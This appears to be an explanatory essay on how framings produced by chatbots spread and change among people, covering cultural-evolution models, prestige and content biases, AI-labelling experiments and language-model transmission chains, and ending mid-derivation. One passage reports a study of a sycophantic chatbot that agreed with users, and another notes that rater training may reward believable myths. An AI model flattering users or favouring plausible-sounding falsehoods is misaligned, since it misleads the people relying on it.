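# How framings produced by language models spread and change in human culture

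## How cultural evolution explains what spreads, changes and lasts

Cultural evolution is the study of how words, stories, beliefs and practices change as people learn them from one another. The field took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when a few researchers took the mathematics biologists use for genes in a population and adapted it to things people learn, which pass between friends and strangers as readily as from parent to child. People now also learn from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who picks up an argument from a chatbot may repeat it to a friend who never saw the chatbot's answer, and the argument can then spread from person to person as other ideas do.

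An argument usually includes a framing, which is a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects of it and suggests how to judge it. For example, a city might plan to charge drivers for entering its centre. One framing presents the charge as a tax that burdens people who need a car to get to work. Another presents traffic as a queue for scarce road space, in which drivers already wait and would now pay money instead. Both framings can be accurate, but the first leads people to ask whether the charge is fair to commuters, and the second how best to share out the road.

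Suppose a commuter asks a chatbot about the plan and gets the queue framing in four careful paragraphs, with exceptions for deliveries and disabled drivers. At lunch the commuter tells a friend that people already pay to drive into town, in hours rather than money. The friend likes this and posts it that evening as "We already have a congestion charge. It's called traffic." Several hundred people read the post. None of them can tell that a chatbot had a part in it, and the friend may not know either, because the commuter never mentioned it.

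The two framings are variants, which are competing forms of something that people can copy. The chatbot was the commuter's source, and the commuter was the friend's. (The literature's term for a source is "cultural model", which is easily confused with language models and mathematical models.) Between the chatbot's answer and the post, the framing went through mutation, a change in a variant when someone remembers or retells it. Four paragraphs shrank to two short sentences, and the exceptions for disabled drivers disappeared. The framing's provenance, the record or memory of where it came from, was lost at lunch. If many people who started from quite different answers all arrive at the same joke about traffic, the joke is an attractor, a form towards which retellings drift from different starting points. If people still use the framing in recognisable form years later, especially after chatbots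 have stopped producing it, it has stabilised.

### Choosing, remembering and passing on

Each handover in this story could have failed at several points. The commuter might have skimmed the answer, forgotten it by lunch, or remembered it but talked about something else. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) sorts the relevant experiments into three stages that Eriksson and Coultas proposed in 2014: people choose what to take in, store it and retrieve it from memory, and choose what to pass on.

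A content bias is a tendency to notice, remember or pass on a variant because of what it says, and its strength can differ between stages. At the choosing stage, people who picked urban legends to read from a list of headlines preferred the more disgusting ones, and participants in a news-reading study showed more interest in negative stories. But attention does not always lead to choice, since, as Stubbersfield points out, people may spot something unpleasant quickly in order to look away from it. The evidence on stereotypes is mixed, because surprising claims attract attention but people also seek out claims that confirm what they believe. People remember emotional material better than neutral material, and they can also change what they remember. In one experiment, ambiguous information became negative as people passed it along.

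Most of what researchers know about content bias comes from the memory stage, because their standard tool is the transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant retells what the previous one passed on. Participants have to read the story and pass it on, so the experiment leaves out the two stages of choice. Online, people often choose what to read and share without having to remember it, as when a reader forwards the post about traffic. A framing that is easy to remember has an advantage at the lunch table that it may lose on a social network, where getting people to stop scrolling matters more. Asking a chatbot changes the choosing stage again, because the commuter picked the question but the language model supplied the framing.

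### Whom people copy

People also choose what to copy based on who is speaking. Prestige bias is a tendency to copy a source because others respect it. Success bias is a tendency to copy the source with the best visible results. *Model 4*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial *Simulation Models of Cultural Evolution in R* (2025), notes that the success may have nothing to do with what people copy. For example, a student shows success bias by copying everything the top student does, including what they eat for breakfast, rather than adopting a revision method because it works. Chatbot users can make the same mistake. Seeing a chatbot fix a spreadsheet gives a user a reason to trust it with spreadsheets, but a weaker reason to adopt its view of road charges.

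The field long paid more attention to such biases about sources than to content. Stubbersfield argues that content matters at least as much, citing among others Berl and colleagues, who found that a story's content affected its transmission more than the prestige of its teller. Studies of how people choose inspirational quotations and how conspiracy theories spread support the same conclusion. The two kinds of bias are also hard to separate in practice, because the content of a message can affect how people judge its source. In an experiment by Boyer and Parren, people judged a source more competent when it mentioned a threat.

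Conformity is a tendency to copy common variants more often than their share of the population would warrant. Jansson (2026) illustrates its effect in *Modelling cultural evolution* with a simulation of five restaurants. If each new guest copies a randomly chosen earlier guest, the crowds are uneven but the lead changes over the evening. If guests favour fuller restaurants more than in proportion to their crowds, one restaurant comes to dominate, although the simulation doesn't give it better food. Jansson also describes an experiment on a music market, in which hits were bigger and harder to predict when listeners could see each other's choices. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a framing has strong content. A language model that gives thousands of people the same answer in the same week could give a framing an early lead, which conformity would then turn into dominance.

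### Machine culture

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI now acts at once on all three processes that Darwinian accounts of culture rest on. New variants appear (variation), people acquire them from others (transmission), and some become more common than others because people adopt them at different rates (selection). Earlier, the printing press changed transmission, and the arrival of gunpowder from China changed variation in Europe. The paper calls culture that machines mediate or generate "machine culture".

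Their best evidence concerns variation and comes from the board game Go. The quality of professional players' decisions, as measured by a superhuman Go program, barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Some of the players' new moves resembled neither earlier human play nor AlphaGo's, so they were not only copying the machine. Unlike AlphaGo, which found strategies by playing against itself, language models mainly learn to reproduce what people have written, so their novelty comes from recombining it. Economists already knew the queue framing of the road charge, and the chatbot introduced it to a commuter who does not read economics.

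Brinkmann and colleagues see chatbots as full-fledged sources in cultural transmission. A chatbot can preserve information somewhat as a book does, and it can also answer questions as a teacher does, but for millions of people. This could make the transmission of documented knowledge more faithful. But chatbots also pass on slants in their training text, for example about which sex a nurse or a doctor is likely to be, and small slants tend to grow when a message is passed on many times. More of the message may be lost between people and machines when their slants differ.

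Selection happens in several places. Recommender systems select which posts people see, often to keep them on the site. Before releasing a chatbot, developers train it towards the answers that human raters prefer. Brinkmann and colleagues mention highly believable myths as one possible by-product, since a rater can reward an answer for sounding right. Users then choose among chatbots, and developers train new language models partly on text that older ones wrote. In the commuter's case, raters may have favoured answers in the style of the queue framing months before anyone asked about the road charge, and a ranking algorithm determined how many people saw the friend's post.

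This evidence is uneven. The Go result is a measured change before and after a known date, but in a field where quality can be scored. Most of the rest suggests places to look, and the summary table in *Machine culture* is labelled "tentative conjectures". *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture, because researchers use language models to measure what people think, while chatbots built on the same technology change what people think. So when a framing appears in both chatbot answers and conversation, the overlap alone does not show whether people picked it up from chatbots or chatbots learned it from people.

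The content bias of a sentence also varies with its audience and over time. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, stresses that people adopt ideas that fit with those they already hold, and that the ideas people group together can change. In the 1980s, conservative leaders such as Margaret Thatcher voiced strong concern about climate change, which only later became associated with the left. Language models work as well as they do partly because they have learned such associations from text. The queue framing may appeal to people who like markets but bore others, so any single number for its appeal is an average over a particular population.

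### A small mathematical model

With that caution, a single number is still a good way to see how appeal, loss and supply interact. The illustration below uses invented round numbers.

Divide time into rounds. In each round everyone copies a framing of the road charge from somebody else. Let $p$ be the share of people who use the queue framing. Its content bias is $s$: each of its users counts as $1+s$ possible sources, where a user of any other framing counts as one. The share of copying that goes to the queue framing is then $p(1+s)$ divided by $p(1+s)+(1-p)$, which simplifies to $p(1+s)/(1+ps)$. Finally, a share $m$ of those copies fails through mutation, because the person garbles the framing into something else. The share in the next round is

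$$p' = (1-m)\,\frac{p(1+s)}{1+ps}$$

When the framing is rare, $ps$ is close to zero and the share is multiplied by about $(1-m)(1+s)$ each round, so the framing spreads only if that product exceeds 1. With $s = 0.10$ and $m = 0.05$, the product is 1.045. The framing grows by about 4.5% a round at first, then slows as fewer people are left to adopt it. It settles where $1+ps$ equals 1.045, which is at 45% of the population, with no further supply from anyone. With the same appeal and $m = 0.10$, the product is 0.99 and the framing dies out. At this level of appeal, a rare framing can spread only if less than about 9% of copies are lost.

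*Model 3* in Mesoudi's tutorial is a simpler textbook version without mutation. A favoured variant follows $p' = p + p(1-p)s$, and any positive $s$ eventually carries it to everyone. With mutation, a slightly attractive framing that people often repeat incorrectly will disappear. Even a successful framing spreads slowly. Starting from 1% of the population, it needs about 86 rounds to get halfway to its final level, so an observer who checked after ten rounds could easily conclude that it won't spread.

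Now add a language model that always uses the queue framing. It supplies a share $c$ of all the messages people might copy, and each of its messages carries prestige weight $w$, where a person's message has weight 1. Its share of copying is

$$h = \frac{wc}{wc+1-c}$$

Suppose the framing is neutral ($s = 0$), so that nobody prefers it for what it says. Suppose also that people who copy straight from the language model get it right, since they have the text before them, while copies from other people fail at rate $m$. Then $p' = h + (1-h)(1-m)p$, and the share settles at

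$$\frac{h}{1-(1-h)(1-m)}$$

With $c$ at 1% and $m$ at 0.05, this gives about 17% for $w = 1$ and about 29% for $w = 2$. (If direct copies failed at the same rate, the levels would be 16% and 27%.) In the first case, 1% of the messages can keep a sixth of the population using a framing that nobody particularly likes, because people pass it on for some time before they lose it. Each round, 1% flows in and 5% of existing users lose the framing, and the two balance when roughly one person in six uses it.

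When the language model stops supplying the framing, the framing's share falls by 5% a round and halves in 13 or 14 rounds. Doubling the prestige weight delays the decline by only about ten rounds, because the share starts higher but falls at the same rate. The outcome is very different if the framing has some appeal, as the table shows for a language model that supplies 1% of messages at ordinary weight.

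| Framing | Share while the supply lasts | After the supply stops |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, 5% of copies lost | 17% | Falls by 5% a round towards zero |
| Appealing ($s = 0.10$), 5% lost | 54% | Settles at 45% |
| Appealing ($s = 0.10$), 10% lost | 24% | Falls towards zero, by about 3% a round at first and 1% later |

An appealing framing can persist after its source stops producing it, but a neutral one needs continued supply. While both are still being produced, they can be hard to tell apart, because a neutral framing from a prestigious source can spread as widely as an appealing one that comes from an ordinary source and that people often garble.

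Jansson makes the standard point that a formal model like this one can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but never that it did produce it. Real people do not all copy once a round, and they mix mostly with people like themselves. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the language model always uses the same framing. If it used the queue framing in only half its answers, the 17% would fall to about 8%.

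That assumption explains an apparent conflict with other theoretical work. In *Weak content preferences stabilize culture*, Acerbi and de Courson studied populations in which people copy prestigious individuals and also slightly prefer one variant. The preferred variant always won in the end, and stronger prestige bias only made it win sooner. By "preference" they mean that in each round people switch to the variant with some small probability, whether or not they have met anyone who uses it, which is a stronger force than the content bias $s$ above. But prestige matters so little in their work mainly because prestigious individuals hold, on average, the same variants as everyone else, so copying them adds noise without favoring any variant. A chatbot that gives the same framing to everyone who asks is a prestigious source that does favor one variant, for as long as it keeps answering that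 way. Once it stops, only content still favors one framing over another.

Acerbi and de Courson found one exception, in populations where people strongly tend to copy the majority. There, a rare variant that people only weakly prefer stays rare, and more than three quarters of people keep the other one. Once the probability of switching passes one in eight, the rare variant takes over completely. A framing that people slowly come to like more could therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread widely.

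### Selective copying or reconstruction

In the equations above, a retelling either preserves a framing or loses it. Some researchers think this misdescribes how people pass things on, and the debate has continued since the 1990s. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) illustrates the disagreement with baby names and Cinderella. Parents usually pick a name already in use and copy it exactly, so names rise and fall because parents choose some over others. Nobody retells Cinderella word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep appearing. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and those who follow him argue that each teller rebuilds the story from memory, and that some parts are especially easy to rebuild. In their view, the story lasts because tellers' errors all push it toward the same version.

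*Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) tested whether copying errors that lean towards a particular form could keep a tradition stable by themselves. The paper simulated a hundred items scattered over a square, and in each step every new item took its form from a randomly chosen old one. When copying errors were small and random, the population looked steady from one step to the next but drifted over thousands of steps. With selection, where each new item derived from the better placed of two old ones, the population gathered at the centre and stayed there. The same happened without selection or faithful copying when each new item tended to land nearer the centre than its original did. The simulations were meant to show that this is possible, and they leave open how often real traditions work this way. They do show that accurate copying alone is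 not enough to make a tradition last.

Henrich and Boyd argued that selection wins when it conflicts with the pull of attractors. In their example, people tend to think of the moon either as a being with intentions or as a big rock, and retellings of anything in between drift towards one or the other. If people copy believers in the rock even slightly more often, everyone ends up believing in the rock, however strong the pull of the other idea. Claidière and Sperber replied that this follows only because selection favours a view that is already an attractor. If selection instead favours a mixed theory of the moon, the population still ends at one of the extremes. If the pull of the attractors is probabilistic, the result depends on which force is stronger. Acerbi and Mesoudi find the reply more convincing but doubt that mathematics alone can settle the matter. A balanced chatbot answer about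 the road charge may well be like the mixed theory, with people at lunch turning it into a slogan for one side however much raters reward balance.

The two accounts do make different predictions. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, sets several of them out with simulations:

- Selective copying starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, because a rare variant gives people few chances to copy it. Reconstruction is fast from the start, since nobody needs to meet the favoured form in order to drift towards it. This is the least reliable test, because differences between individuals can make reconstruction look slow at first too.
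- Selective copying works faster in large populations, which contain more variants to choose from. Reconstruction happens inside one head at a time, and population size makes no difference to it.
- Selective copying leaves a trail of gradually improving forms.

The sound holes of violins show signs of selection. They changed from circles to the modern f-shape over several centuries, in steps small enough to be workshop errors, while makers copied the instruments that happened to sound better. Blood-letting looks more like reconstruction. It arose as a treatment in many separate societies, and people retelling stories about accidental cuts in laboratory studies spontaneously turned them into stories about blood-letting as a cure. The size of the changes over time can also help distinguish the two processes. In a simulation by Acerbi and colleagues, copies under selection resembled their originals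 to the same degree throughout, whereas changes under reconstruction were large at first and small once the population had neared the attractor.

If framings from language models spread mainly by selection, particular wordings should survive several retellings, and a researcher could trace them back. If reconstruction dominates, the wording should vanish almost at once, and people who asked different chatbots, or read a newspaper instead, would end up making much the same remark about traffic. The remark's origin would then be hard to trace, since retellings that converge look alike wherever they began. The language model would also have had less influence than it seemed to have, because people would have made a similar remark without it.

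The neutral queue framing could reach the same share without a language model if people drifted into it unprompted. If 1% of the people who use other framings did so each round, and 5% of its users still lost it, its share would settle at one sixth, the same 17% that a language model produced with 1% of the messages. A survey taken at that point could not distinguish the two cases. Changing the language model's answers could, because the share would then decline only in the population where the model had sustained it.

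People probably both choose which material to pass on and change it as they retell it. Eriksson and Coultas, whose experiments Acerbi and Mesoudi review, compared the two processes using stories that varied in how disgusting they were. When participants retold what they had read, the disgusting parts survived better. When they instead chose what to read and what to pass on unchanged, the disgusting stories again did better. The mild material disappeared entirely under choice but only partly under retelling, which suggests that choice was the stronger filter, at least for disgust. Mesoudi warns that most transmission chain experiments cannot make this comparison, because they give participants no choice of material and so can only show how people transform it.

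The answer also depends on the size of the unit. Acerbi and Mesoudi observe that retellings of Cinderella keep the plot but rebuild the sentences, though they may reuse many of the same words. The friend's post keeps the chatbot's central idea but none of its sentences. Researchers who count how often people say a word that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve", are looking for copied words because exact matches are easy to recognise, but their count would miss the post about traffic.

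## A storyteller's prestige against the content of the story

The friend may have posted the joke about traffic because they found it funny, or because they trusted the commuter on anything to do with roads. Experimenters can separate content bias from prestige bias by having people of different standing tell the same story. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues did this with invented creation myths in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (2021).

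### Two myths in two accents

A professional author wrote two new creation stories for the experiment, modelled on five real ones, so that no participant could have heard them before. In "Muki", a child abandoned by its parents shapes a rugged landscape and the creatures that live there. In "Taka & Toro", two jealous seafaring siblings compete for the friendship of the people they created. The researchers divided each story of about 850 words into roughly 270 propositions (small units of meaning) and edited the texts until both had similar proportions of social, survival, emotional, moral, rational and counterintuitive content. Rational content explains causes and effects. Counterintuitive content breaks everyday expectations about living things, minds or physical objects, for example when a spider turns into another animal.

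Prestige came from the speaker's accent. Participants heard one story in Received Pronunciation, the traditional accent of educated speech in England, and the other in a less prestigious accent, which was West Country English for British participants and an inland Southern accent for Americans. Berl and colleagues recruited 96 people in the UK and 100 in the US, and excluded 33 because of recording errors or outside interference, such as a second person helping with the retelling. The remaining 163 heard the first story once, played a distracting memory game with unfamiliar symbols for about five minutes, and then retold the story aloud in as much detail as they could. They then did the same with the other story and accent. The researchers scored a proposition as recalled if the retelling kept its meaning, even in different words.

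Participants recalled only 14.3% of the propositions. An odds ratio compares the odds of recall with and without each feature, so 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.16 (95% interval 1.11 to 1.22) for the prestigious accent and 1.86 (1.22 to 2.84) for survival content, such as food or predators. Social content and negative emotion had still larger effects, and biologically counterintuitive content had the largest, at 7.56 (3.91 to 14.60). If a particular listener had a one in seven (14.3%) chance of recalling a statement, the prestigious accent would raise that chance to about 16%, and survival content would raise it to about 24%.

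The largest of these figures needs some caution because spiders turn into other animals four times in a row in "Muki", and Berl and colleagues suspect that the repetition may have helped people remember those statements. Moral, rational and positive emotional content had no reliable effect. Together, the measured features of the stories, accents and participants explained only about a tenth of the variation in recall. Unexplained differences between individual listeners and statements accounted for about four times as much.

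The accent made a clear difference to statements that had none of the listed kinds of content, which suggests that people fall back on a speaker's prestige when the content gives them no cue. This is not established, because the accent also helped with everyday social statements, which do contain a cue. In addition, finding a significant effect for one kind of content but not another is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct test.

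The experiment has other limits. It covers a single retelling, and participants gained nothing by remembering more. Accent was the only sign of prestige, and listeners may not treat a prestigious accent as evidence that someone knows about creation myths. Recall also differs from belief, since a person can remember that spiders became other animals without believing it.

Testing a single retelling probably overstates how much prestige would matter over several. The next listener hears the story in the participant's voice, so the original speaker's accent can help only once, but the predators remain in the story and can help again. On the figures above, survival content makes a statement about 1.7 times as likely to be kept in one retelling. If that ratio held for three retellings, the advantage from content would grow to a factor of about four and a half, while the advantage from the first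 speaker's accent would stay at about 1.1.

Jiménez and Mesoudi (2020), in *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments*, studied how people retell material closer to a political framing. The 192 British participants, in chains of four, read and recalled arguments for and against replacing school textbooks with tablets. The researchers attributed the arguments to sources who differed in prestige and in the relevance of their expertise. Neither difference reliably affected how accurately participants passed on the arguments.

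### Why people copy the prestigious

The standard theory gives prestige a much larger role than these results suggest. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most skilled members of their group and copy them. Skill is often hard to judge directly. A good hunter, for example, can come home with nothing several days in a row. Learners can instead watch whom others listen to and copy. They also flatter and help skilled people to stay near them and learn more. This willing deference distinguishes prestige from dominance, which depends on fear.

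The theory also predicts that prestige will carry over from one subject to another. A learner cannot easily tell whether a hunter succeeds because of the bow, the tracking or the sleeping habits, so the learner may do better by copying all three, even if some are useless. This could help explain why people listen to actors about matters other than acting.

*Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the evidence, distinguishes a source's own traits, such as age, confidence or a job title, from other people's behaviour towards the source. Confidence is easy to fake, but the attention of a whole group is harder. The review found mixed support for the theory of prestige-biased learning. Among the Hadza in Tanzania, men with a reputation for hunting tended to have better aim, pull the bow harder and know more about animal calls. Among the Tsimane in Bolivia, one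 study found no link between men's standing and their knowledge of medicinal plants, but villagers had been asked to name "important" men, so the study may have measured power rather than prestige. Preschool children favoured foods and objects chosen by an adult whom bystanders had watched closely, but in another experiment children copied pointless actions from watched and ignored adults equally often.

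Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, measured when people rely on prestige. They put 800 people into 80 groups of ten and asked them to judge whether a picture contained more blue or yellow dots. After each judgement, participants chose a group member to copy. They could see each member's prestige, measured by how often others had copied that member, and each member's accuracy on the last one, three, five or ten trials. When participants saw accuracy for only one trial, they gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy. When they saw it for ten trials, they gave prestige 0.40 times as much weight.

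People therefore used prestige most when they had little other information, which is also when it was least informative. In the groups that saw only one trial, the link between members' prestige and their accuracy was weak and uncertain. Groups with better information produced prestige rankings that matched their members' accuracy more closely.

Prestige also feeds on itself. In the mathematical model that Morgan and colleagues used, a source whose past followers have given it prestige $P$ has a weight of

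$$(1+P)^{s}$$

when distance between people plays no part. Here $s$ is people's sensitivity to prestige, which the experiment put at 2.76. At that value, doubling $1+P$ makes a source almost seven times as likely to attract the next follower, relative to its rivals. In simulations without distance, any sensitivity of 1.5 or more led the whole population to copy one individual.

These results are compatible with those of Berl and colleagues because the two experiments examined different stages of transmission. Participants who listened to the myths could not choose the speaker and were tested on what they remembered, whereas those who judged dots chose whom to copy and had nothing to remember. Prestige may matter most when people decide whom to consult, and content when they remember and repeat what they heard. Computer programming contests fit this account, since entrants can see and reuse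 each other's code. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* reports that past leaders in these contests had extra influence, even through entries that did not take the lead.

### Whether a language model has prestige

A chatbot has several traits that people treat as signs of prestige. Its answers are fluent and usually confident, and its users know that many other people consult it. But nobody needs to flatter a chatbot to gain access to it, so there is no exchange of deference for teaching, which is central to Henrich and Gil-White's theory. Users could still infer that a source so many people consult probably knows something.

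*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare the influence of a language model's name with that of its arguments. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then received advice on five of them. In one experiment, the last piece of advice was always wrong and concerned a question the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Some participants saw only a line in which "the LLM Assistant" stated its answer. This persuaded 17% of them, while a conversation with the language model persuaded 42%, so argument added considerably to the influence of the name and a bare answer.

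The same experiment tested success bias. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Among them, 67% accepted the final false answer from a language model that had been right four times, against 21% when it had been wrong four times. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. People can copy the successful only if they can see who has succeeded, and someone who asks a chatbot whether a road charge is fair will never see a correct answer.

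In a further experiment, participants relied on language models more than on human advisers, by 83% to 65%. The researchers described both only as "an advisor", so the difference came from what the language models wrote and does not show that participants respected AI more than people.

### The same message under different names

To isolate the effect of the credited source's name, researchers must keep the words the same and change only the credit. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Participants read a message by the language model GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies: research on engineering the climate, importing drugs, paying college athletes or making social media platforms liable for content. The researchers credited the message to an expert AI model, a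 human policy expert or nobody.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Those labelled as written by AI were 1.04 points less persuasive than those credited to a human expert (95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more) and 0.11 points more persuasive than those with no label (interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more). About nine in ten people believed the label they saw, so disbelief does not explain the result. The results rule out an AI label removing most of a message's effect, but it could still reduce the effect by a few points. Among older participants, messages credited to AI did about 3 points worse than those credited to a human expert.

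In the conditions Gallegos and colleagues tested, an AI label seems to change the prestige weight $w$ of a message very little. They prompted GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement, which may persuade people whoever the author is. They also called the AI an "expert" and chose policies on which few people held firm views.

Other studies also indicate that labels change opinions of the source more than they change its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. Telling people that they were talking to an AI made no measurable difference to how they saw it. Stronger warnings about its flattery made it seem less objective, but hardly reduced the influence of its advice. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*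 (2026), 28% of participants mistook an AI dialogue for a conversation between humans. They rated its credibility 4.18 on average, compared with 4.11 among those who recognised the AI. The study did not assign participants' beliefs about the author, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment with labels.

Some labels do reduce trust or belief. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments, trusted comments credited to a human more than comments credited to AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found only limited effects beyond the one in its title. These findings do not contradict those of Gallegos and colleagues, because a reader can rate a post as less accurate and still adopt its view of the issue. However, Gallegos and colleagues' participants did not rate the labelled messages as less accurate.

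Labels can also affect unlabelled posts. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labelling AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated. But it also made participants more willing to believe false claims with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled ones. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment about whether the claim was true, though it only described how the image was made.

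People may share a post they doubt or keep quiet about one they believe, so a label's effect on sharing is a separate question from its effect on belief. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect of the label on intentions to share. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found that labels reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that mentioned only the AI origin had little effect on intentions to engage with them. Labels that warned of harm did more to discourage sharing. These results come from survey answers, and people who say they would share a message may never do so.

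Most of these experiments compare AI with an expert or with an unspecified human. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) also included ordinary people, represented by an online community forum. The researchers gave 285 participants advice with the same facts, figures and recommendation, but varied its style and the source displayed above it. People rated advice in the style of a certified financial planner above advice in the style of an AI assistant on nine of ten measures, and still did on eight when there was no source label. Part of what looks like respect for experts is therefore a response to their writing style, which a language model can imitate.

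It may also be getting harder to convince readers that a person wrote a text. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), researchers told 50 learners that feedback on their programming came from a human teaching assistant, and 23 did not believe it. The learners who believed it behaved differently from those who did not. Experiments that average the two groups together could therefore miss a real effect of the source. Outside the laboratory, some readers will suspect AI even when a text is credited to a person.

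### Facts, taste and identity

The average preference for humans over AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation in consumers' responses. The difference varied with the label and the subject, so the average is a poor guide to any one case.

Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), tries to explain the variation. It covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not need tailoring to an individual. They favoured it for forecasting a product's sales or dating a painting, but not for recommending films or diagnosing skin cancer, where AI does at least as well as people. Recruiters and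 applicants may therefore judge the same system differently, if recruiters see ranking CVs as an impersonal task and applicants feel that it concerns who they are. The meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways, so its evidence supports the explanation but does not prove it.

On this account, the commuter might accept a chatbot's figures on queues but resist its opinion on who should pay. A framing can blur that distinction. "We already pay in hours" sounds like a fact about traffic but also makes the charge seem more reasonable, so someone who trusts chatbots on facts may accept the judgment along with the fact. Because of the policies Gallegos and colleagues chose, their study doesn't show how an AI label would affect a dispute where people's opinions are part of their identity.

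### Leaving out the source

The label reaches a second reader only if the first reader mentions it. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* found that people have trouble passing on beliefs they accepted out of deference, partly because they fail to cite the authority that convinced them. They may leave it out to protect their reputation. On one internet forum the paper describes, supporters of vaccination argued mostly from personal experience, although most had presumably relied on experts when they vaccinated their children.

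People who learned something from a chatbot have a further reason not to say so. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI lost some of their audience's trust, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The commuter who presents the queue framing as a personal insight avoids that loss of trust. The friend then judges the framing by its content and the commuter's standing, not by any respect or distrust for the chatbot.

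## Texts retold along chains of language models

In the story of the road charge, a person passed the queue framing on to the friend, but many texts now go through several language models before anyone reads them. One system condenses a news report, another rewrites it for a newsletter, and an assistant summarises the newsletter for a subscriber. To study how this changes a text, researchers have run transmission chains with language models in place of human participants.

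The psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularised the method in the 1930s. His English participants retold "The War of the Ghosts", a story with mythological elements from an unfamiliar culture. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) recount how one reteller turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts", which made more sense to an English listener. The story grew shorter and more coherent until it reached a conventional form, and then changed little.

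### The first chains with ChatGPT

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) reports an early experiment that is now mainly of historical interest, because it used the ChatGPT of January 2023. Acerbi and Stubbersfield took the material of five earlier experiments with people, including the two creation myths that Berl and colleagues had commissioned. They asked ChatGPT to summarise and shorten each text, then repeated the request twice, each time on the latest summary. They ran five of these three-step chains for each experiment and counted which items of the original survived. All five preregistered hypotheses held, with ChatGPT keeping more of the kinds of content that people tend to keep.

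| Content that ChatGPT favoured | Example | Example of what it favoured less | Average advantage in share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with gender stereotypes | A wife cooks for her husband's boss | She goes out for drinks with friends first | 6 points |
| Negative | A passenger sits near a man with a bad cold | The airline moves her to business class | 12 points |
| Social | A student has an affair with a professor | The student wakes up late | 32 points |
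| Threat-related | A shoe's strap can cause sprained ankles | Its fabric may smell | 52 points |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive | The hairs of a chin become spiders | Other content of the two myths | 8 points |

In its summaries, ChatGPT also interpreted most ambiguous details negatively. In one such detail from the airline story, a man takes an old woman's bag and could be either helping her or stealing it.

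People probably have these biases because noticing threats and knowing about their neighbours helped their ancestors. ChatGPT has no ancestors, so Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace its preferences to its training text, which reflects the biases of the people who wrote it and passed it on. Two differences from the human results fit this explanation. People keep gossip and other social information equally well, but ChatGPT strongly preferred the gossip. People retelling the dinner party story at first remember the details that break the stereotype and favour the conventional ones only later in the chain, whereas ChatGPT favoured the conventional ones from the first summary.

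Three of the five experiments used a single story. Running that story five times shows that ChatGPT treats it consistently, but gives weaker evidence about how it treats negative or social stories in general.

Most of the change happened in the first summary. Breithaupt and colleagues found the same when they gave ChatGPT-3 116 short stories with the instructions they had earlier given to human retellers. ChatGPT shortened each story sharply in the first retelling and changed little after that. People kept changing the stories, and 55–60% of the words and concepts in each retelling were new. One story was about a lonely man who bores his neighbours with politics while his wife is away looking after a grandchild. After three retellings, ChatGPT's version was still about a lonely man who wanted to talk politics, while the human version was about a wife who prefers her grandson's company because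 she and her husband fight over politics.

### Measuring the pull of an attractor

If retellings by language models drift towards a particular form, it should be possible to say where that form lies and how hard it pulls. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, propose a way to measure both. They score a property of the text, such as how positive it is, before the first step and after the fiftieth. They do this for chains that start from very different texts, and fit a straight line:

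$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0$$

Here $y_0$ is the score of the original, $y_{50}$ the score at the end, $I$ the intercept and $s$ the slope. Differences between the originals would be fully preserved if the slope were 1, while a slope of 0 would mean that every chain ends at the same score on average, regardless of the original's score.

Now suppose the final text starts another chain of fifty steps, and the same line applies again. The score stops changing when it reaches a value $y^*$ that the line maps to itself, so that $y^* = I + s\,y^*$, which gives

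$$y^* = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

This is the attractor's position. After $k$ chains in a row, the remaining distance from it is

$$y_{50k} - y^* = s^k\,(y_0 - y^*)$$

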